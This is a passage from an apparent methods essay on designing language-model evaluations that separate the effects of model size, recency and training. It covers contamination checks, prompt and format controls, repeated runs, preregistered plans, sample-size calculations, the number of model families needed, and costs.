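The regression cannot estimate the effect of recency because it treats successive generations, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, as separate families, so any improvement between them becomes part of a family's baseline. Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that differences between their open-data families mix recency with post-training and other family features. They also say that comparing sizes within a family holds the pretraining mixture fixed, but the models can still differ in how much text they were trained on, as in Gemma 3, or in post-training, as in Qwen3. Fine-tuning all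 the models on similar problems would have filled the other four cells.

### Tasks that have been public for different lengths of time

Newer models may score higher because the test was in their training data. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked for this using a benchmark of programming tasks inside Roblox Studio, a program for building games. They published 46 of the 84 main tasks in October 2025 without solutions, and the other 38 in April 2026 with solutions. They then compared how much newer models had improved on each group.

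Suppose a newer model scores 8 points higher than its predecessor on the October tasks and 5 points higher on the April ones. The difference, +3, might mean the newer model had seen some of the October tasks in training. The average difference within each family was +0.7 points for Claude, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The mean of these four averages is −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0.

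This result is weak evidence that the tests were free of contamination. Claude, GPT and GLM models each gained about 6 points between generations, so the interval allows for a contamination effect almost as large as the gain. The October tasks had been public for longer, but only the April tasks had public solutions, and this difference could hide contamination. The method also assumes that real improvements raise scores equally on both groups, and it cannot detect contamination that old and new models share.

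In a stronger version, evaluators would write all the tasks at once, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The random split would make the halves similar in difficulty, so if later models improved more on the published half, exposure to those tasks would be the likely reason.

### Controls to settle in advance

About 78% of the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* are new and unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen them already. Even with new questions, the tester has to check that the scoring works. Turkel and colleagues ran a reference solution for every task, as well as an agent that did nothing. The inactive agent passed 5 of the 113 tasks they kept. They dropped 4 others because of faults in the tasks or their checks.

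The evaluation needs several prompts and answer formats because a single one may suit some model sizes better than others. Romanou and colleagues scored answers twice, once accepting only a letter inside the requested marker and once also accepting other clear statements of the answer. If a small model leads only under the strict rule, it may simply be better at following the format.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model beat the 70-billion one on English questions by 25.2% to 22.7%, although the larger model led by almost 28 points on average in the other 14 languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find it in the requested box. Scoring the responses again and accepting correct answers outside the box would show whether formatting caused the larger model's poor result in English.

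Extra instructions can also have large effects. When Bini and colleagues added a summary of common human errors to three of their questions and told the models to avoid those errors, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points.

The tester should choose one main reasoning-effort setting in advance and also test others. Turkel and colleagues set reasoning effort to "high" for every family that had such a setting, but two developers may mean different things by "high". *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) handles a similar problem by plotting accuracy against tokens used and comparing methods at the same token count. The same approach would work for comparing models.

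Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from models answering the same question differently each time. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, for this purpose, because doing so can change the model's behaviour and even make scores less precise. For AI agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement takes nine complete runs per agent.

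The tester should also record the exact version of each model. Enevoldsen and colleagues list the identifier of every set of weights they downloaded. For closed models, the tester can choose dated versions where the vendor offers them.

Finally, before seeing any results, the tester should publish a plan that lists the models, the main comparison, the smallest difference that would matter, and the result expected under each explanation. For the cataloguing case, the tester might predict that if targeted training caused the small model's lead, the large model will lead once both have had the same training. The tester should also state in the plan which models they would exclude and why. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded one small model because it gave almost empty answers 95% of the time. That is reasonable, but it would be better to set such a rule in advance.

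Naming one main comparison also removes most of the need to correct for multiple tests. Turkel and colleagues found significant differences in 34 of 78 pairs of models, but only 15 remained significant after correction.

### How many questions

When two models answer the same questions, the number needed depends mainly on how often one is right and the other wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed versions of models, for which the difficulty of the benchmark matters only through the disagreements it produces. If each model answers each question once, the number of questions is approximately

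n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of questions on which only one model is right, and g is the true difference in accuracy that the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a true difference of g four times out of five.

If two models disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 625 questions. The models would disagree on about 125 of them, and a model with a 5-point lead would answer about 78 of those correctly, while the other would answer 47 correctly. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900 questions.

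| Questions on which only one model is right | 5-point difference | 2-point difference | 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 625 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 5,900 | 23,500 |

These numbers are for one pair of models. The crossed design has two pairs in each family, one from each generation. If the two pairs' errors are independent, detecting a 5-point average effect of size takes about half as many questions as for one pair (310). Testing whether the effect changed by 5 points between generations takes about twice as many as for one pair (1,250).

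Many benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. *OpenGameEval* has 84 main tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the smallest difference it can typically detect between two models is 9.2 points, or 18.3 points if the analysis ignores that both attempted the same tasks. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for directing requests in 12 languages, has a test set of 322 questions. Its five best systems disagree on only 3.6% of them, yet the largest gap between those systems (2.8 points) is too small to detect at the paper's stricter 1% threshold. The test set has only about 26 questions per language, so the paper does not rank systems by language.

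The questions also have to be different problems. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, about 93% of the uncertainty in a score came from the choice of templates, and adding unlimited new versions of the same 100 templates would have reduced the standard error by only about 3%. An evaluation that needs 625 questions should therefore use 625 different problems rather than 25 versions each of 25 problems.

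A claim that size makes no difference needs its own sample-size calculation, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Showing that two models score within 2 points of each other takes about 4,300 questions if the models are in fact equal and disagree on 20% of questions.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the target difference before the test and deriving the number of questions from it. Someone who instead adds questions until a reversal becomes significant will find too many reversals.

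### How many families

With 625 questions and 20% disagreement, the measured effect of size in one pair of models has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the true effect also varies between families with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example, the measured effects will have a standard deviation across families of about √(4² + 1.8²) = 4.4 points.

Detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% power then takes eight or nine families, while 3 points takes about 19 and 2 points about 40. With only four families, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side of the average.

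Checking whether the results from every family point the same way is a rough test that does not depend on the assumed 4 points. If size had no consistent effect, five families would all agree about 6% of the time and six about 3%, so the test needs at least six families, all in agreement, to pass the 5% threshold.

Studies with fewer families should describe their results as patterns in those families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) does this with four families of three to six models each. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) is similarly cautious about groups of related problems, and treats three groups as too few for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

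The families should also represent the models that the claim is about. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises this issue for claims about models' internal workings, where extending a finding from one model to others needs some justification. Results from six families of dense open-weight models may not apply to closed mixture-of-experts products. In *OpenGameEval*, about 79% of the variation in estimated ability was between families rather than between versions of the same family, so 13 models from four vendors provide far fewer than 13 independent examples.

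### What each kind of tester can do

How much of the design someone can carry out depends on their access to the models.

| Access | What the tester can estimate | What stays mixed together | Disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Effects of product tier, version and reasoning effort | Size, recency and training emphasis | Parameter counts, shared pretraining, distillation, dated versions |
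| Open weights | Effects of size and generation with equal practice | Size and any training that changes with it; the separate causes of recency | Training tokens, data and post-training for each size |
| Ability to train matched models | Effects of parameter count and of each change in training | The developer's own methods and those of other developers | Full recipes and results from every run |

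A person with only API access can still run most of the controls, including fresh questions, several prompts and repeated runs. These are enough to choose a product or to show that a reversal exists, but not to show that size caused the reversal. Romanou and colleagues left commercial models out of their analysis of size because the parameter counts of those models are not public.

Solved examples in the prompt can partly replace fine-tuning, but they give the model much less practice. Vendors could help by publishing a range for total and active parameters, which would show which model is larger without revealing exact counts. A statement that two versions share the same pretraining would also narrow down what had changed between them.

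A group with open-weight models can fill all eight cells. If the small model's lead disappears after fine-tuning, unequal practice is a likely cause. If the lead remains, size is only one possible cause, because fine-tuning on one task does not remove differences in pretraining or distillation. Token counts, data mixtures and post-training details for each size would show which pairs are well matched. With access to the base models, the group could also give both sizes the same post-training.

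A developer can train a small and a large model with both the older and the newer recipe, using several random seeds for each combination. Recency would no longer be a separate factor, because the developer would know every change between the recipes and could test them one at a time.

The effect of size would still depend on what the developer holds fixed. The developer could train both sizes on the same text, which takes more computing for the larger model, or use the same amount of computing for both, which means training the larger model on less text. These comparisons measure different effects of size, so the developer should specify in the plan which one they will use. Other developers would have to repeat the experiment before anyone could make a claim about language models in general.

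### Cost and missing cells

An obvious objection to the full design is its cost, though testing is the cheaper part. Nine families with eight cells each, 625 questions, three prompts, two levels of reasoning effort and three runs come to 810,000 answers. Enevoldsen and colleagues collected about 1.4 million answers in 180 hours of processor time on Nvidia B200 chips. Romanou and colleagues' evaluation, with over 220,000 questions in two languages each, took 600 hours on a different Nvidia chip. Long reasoning and agent tasks would take more processor time.

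The tester can also save money by not running every prompt at every level of effort. When the budget is short, it makes sense to cut repeated runs first, then questions, and model families last. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) offers another way to save, which is to use the same random numbers for both models when they generate their answers. This can reduce the number of samples needed, but it requires control over how a model chooses its tokens, so it suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

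Fine-tuning adds to the cost, but nine families need only 36 fine-tuned models before any repeats. Zhang and colleagues made 1,464, though from models of at most 14 billion parameters. Training matched models from scratch is the expensive part. A developer could start with two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and train each with two recipes and three seeds per recipe, for 12 runs in total. Training all 12 models on a trillion tokens each would take about 3.2 × 10^23 operations by the usual approximation, less than half of what Llama 3 8B took. Most universities could not afford that, but large developers could. The results might not hold for much larger models.

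The shortage of families with matching cells is harder to solve. At least four developers have released open-weight models that roughly fit:

| Developer | Older pair | Newer pair | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Different post-training for the two Qwen3 sizes |
| Ai2 | OLMo 2 7B and 32B | OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B | The newer large model is a later update |
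| Meta | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Much more training text in the newer pair |
| Google | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | Gemma 4 12B and 31B | Different handling of images in the newer pair; small gap in size |

With four complete families, a tester could detect a large average effect but not one of 2 or 3 points. Incomplete families can add evidence if the tester uses a regression with a separate baseline and slope for each family. Two sizes from one generation of a family help estimate the effect of size, and the same size from two generations helps estimate the effect of recency. Only complete families can show whether the effect of size changed between generations.

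Developers could fill more of the gaps by releasing models in the same small and large sizes each generation and keeping the older ones available.
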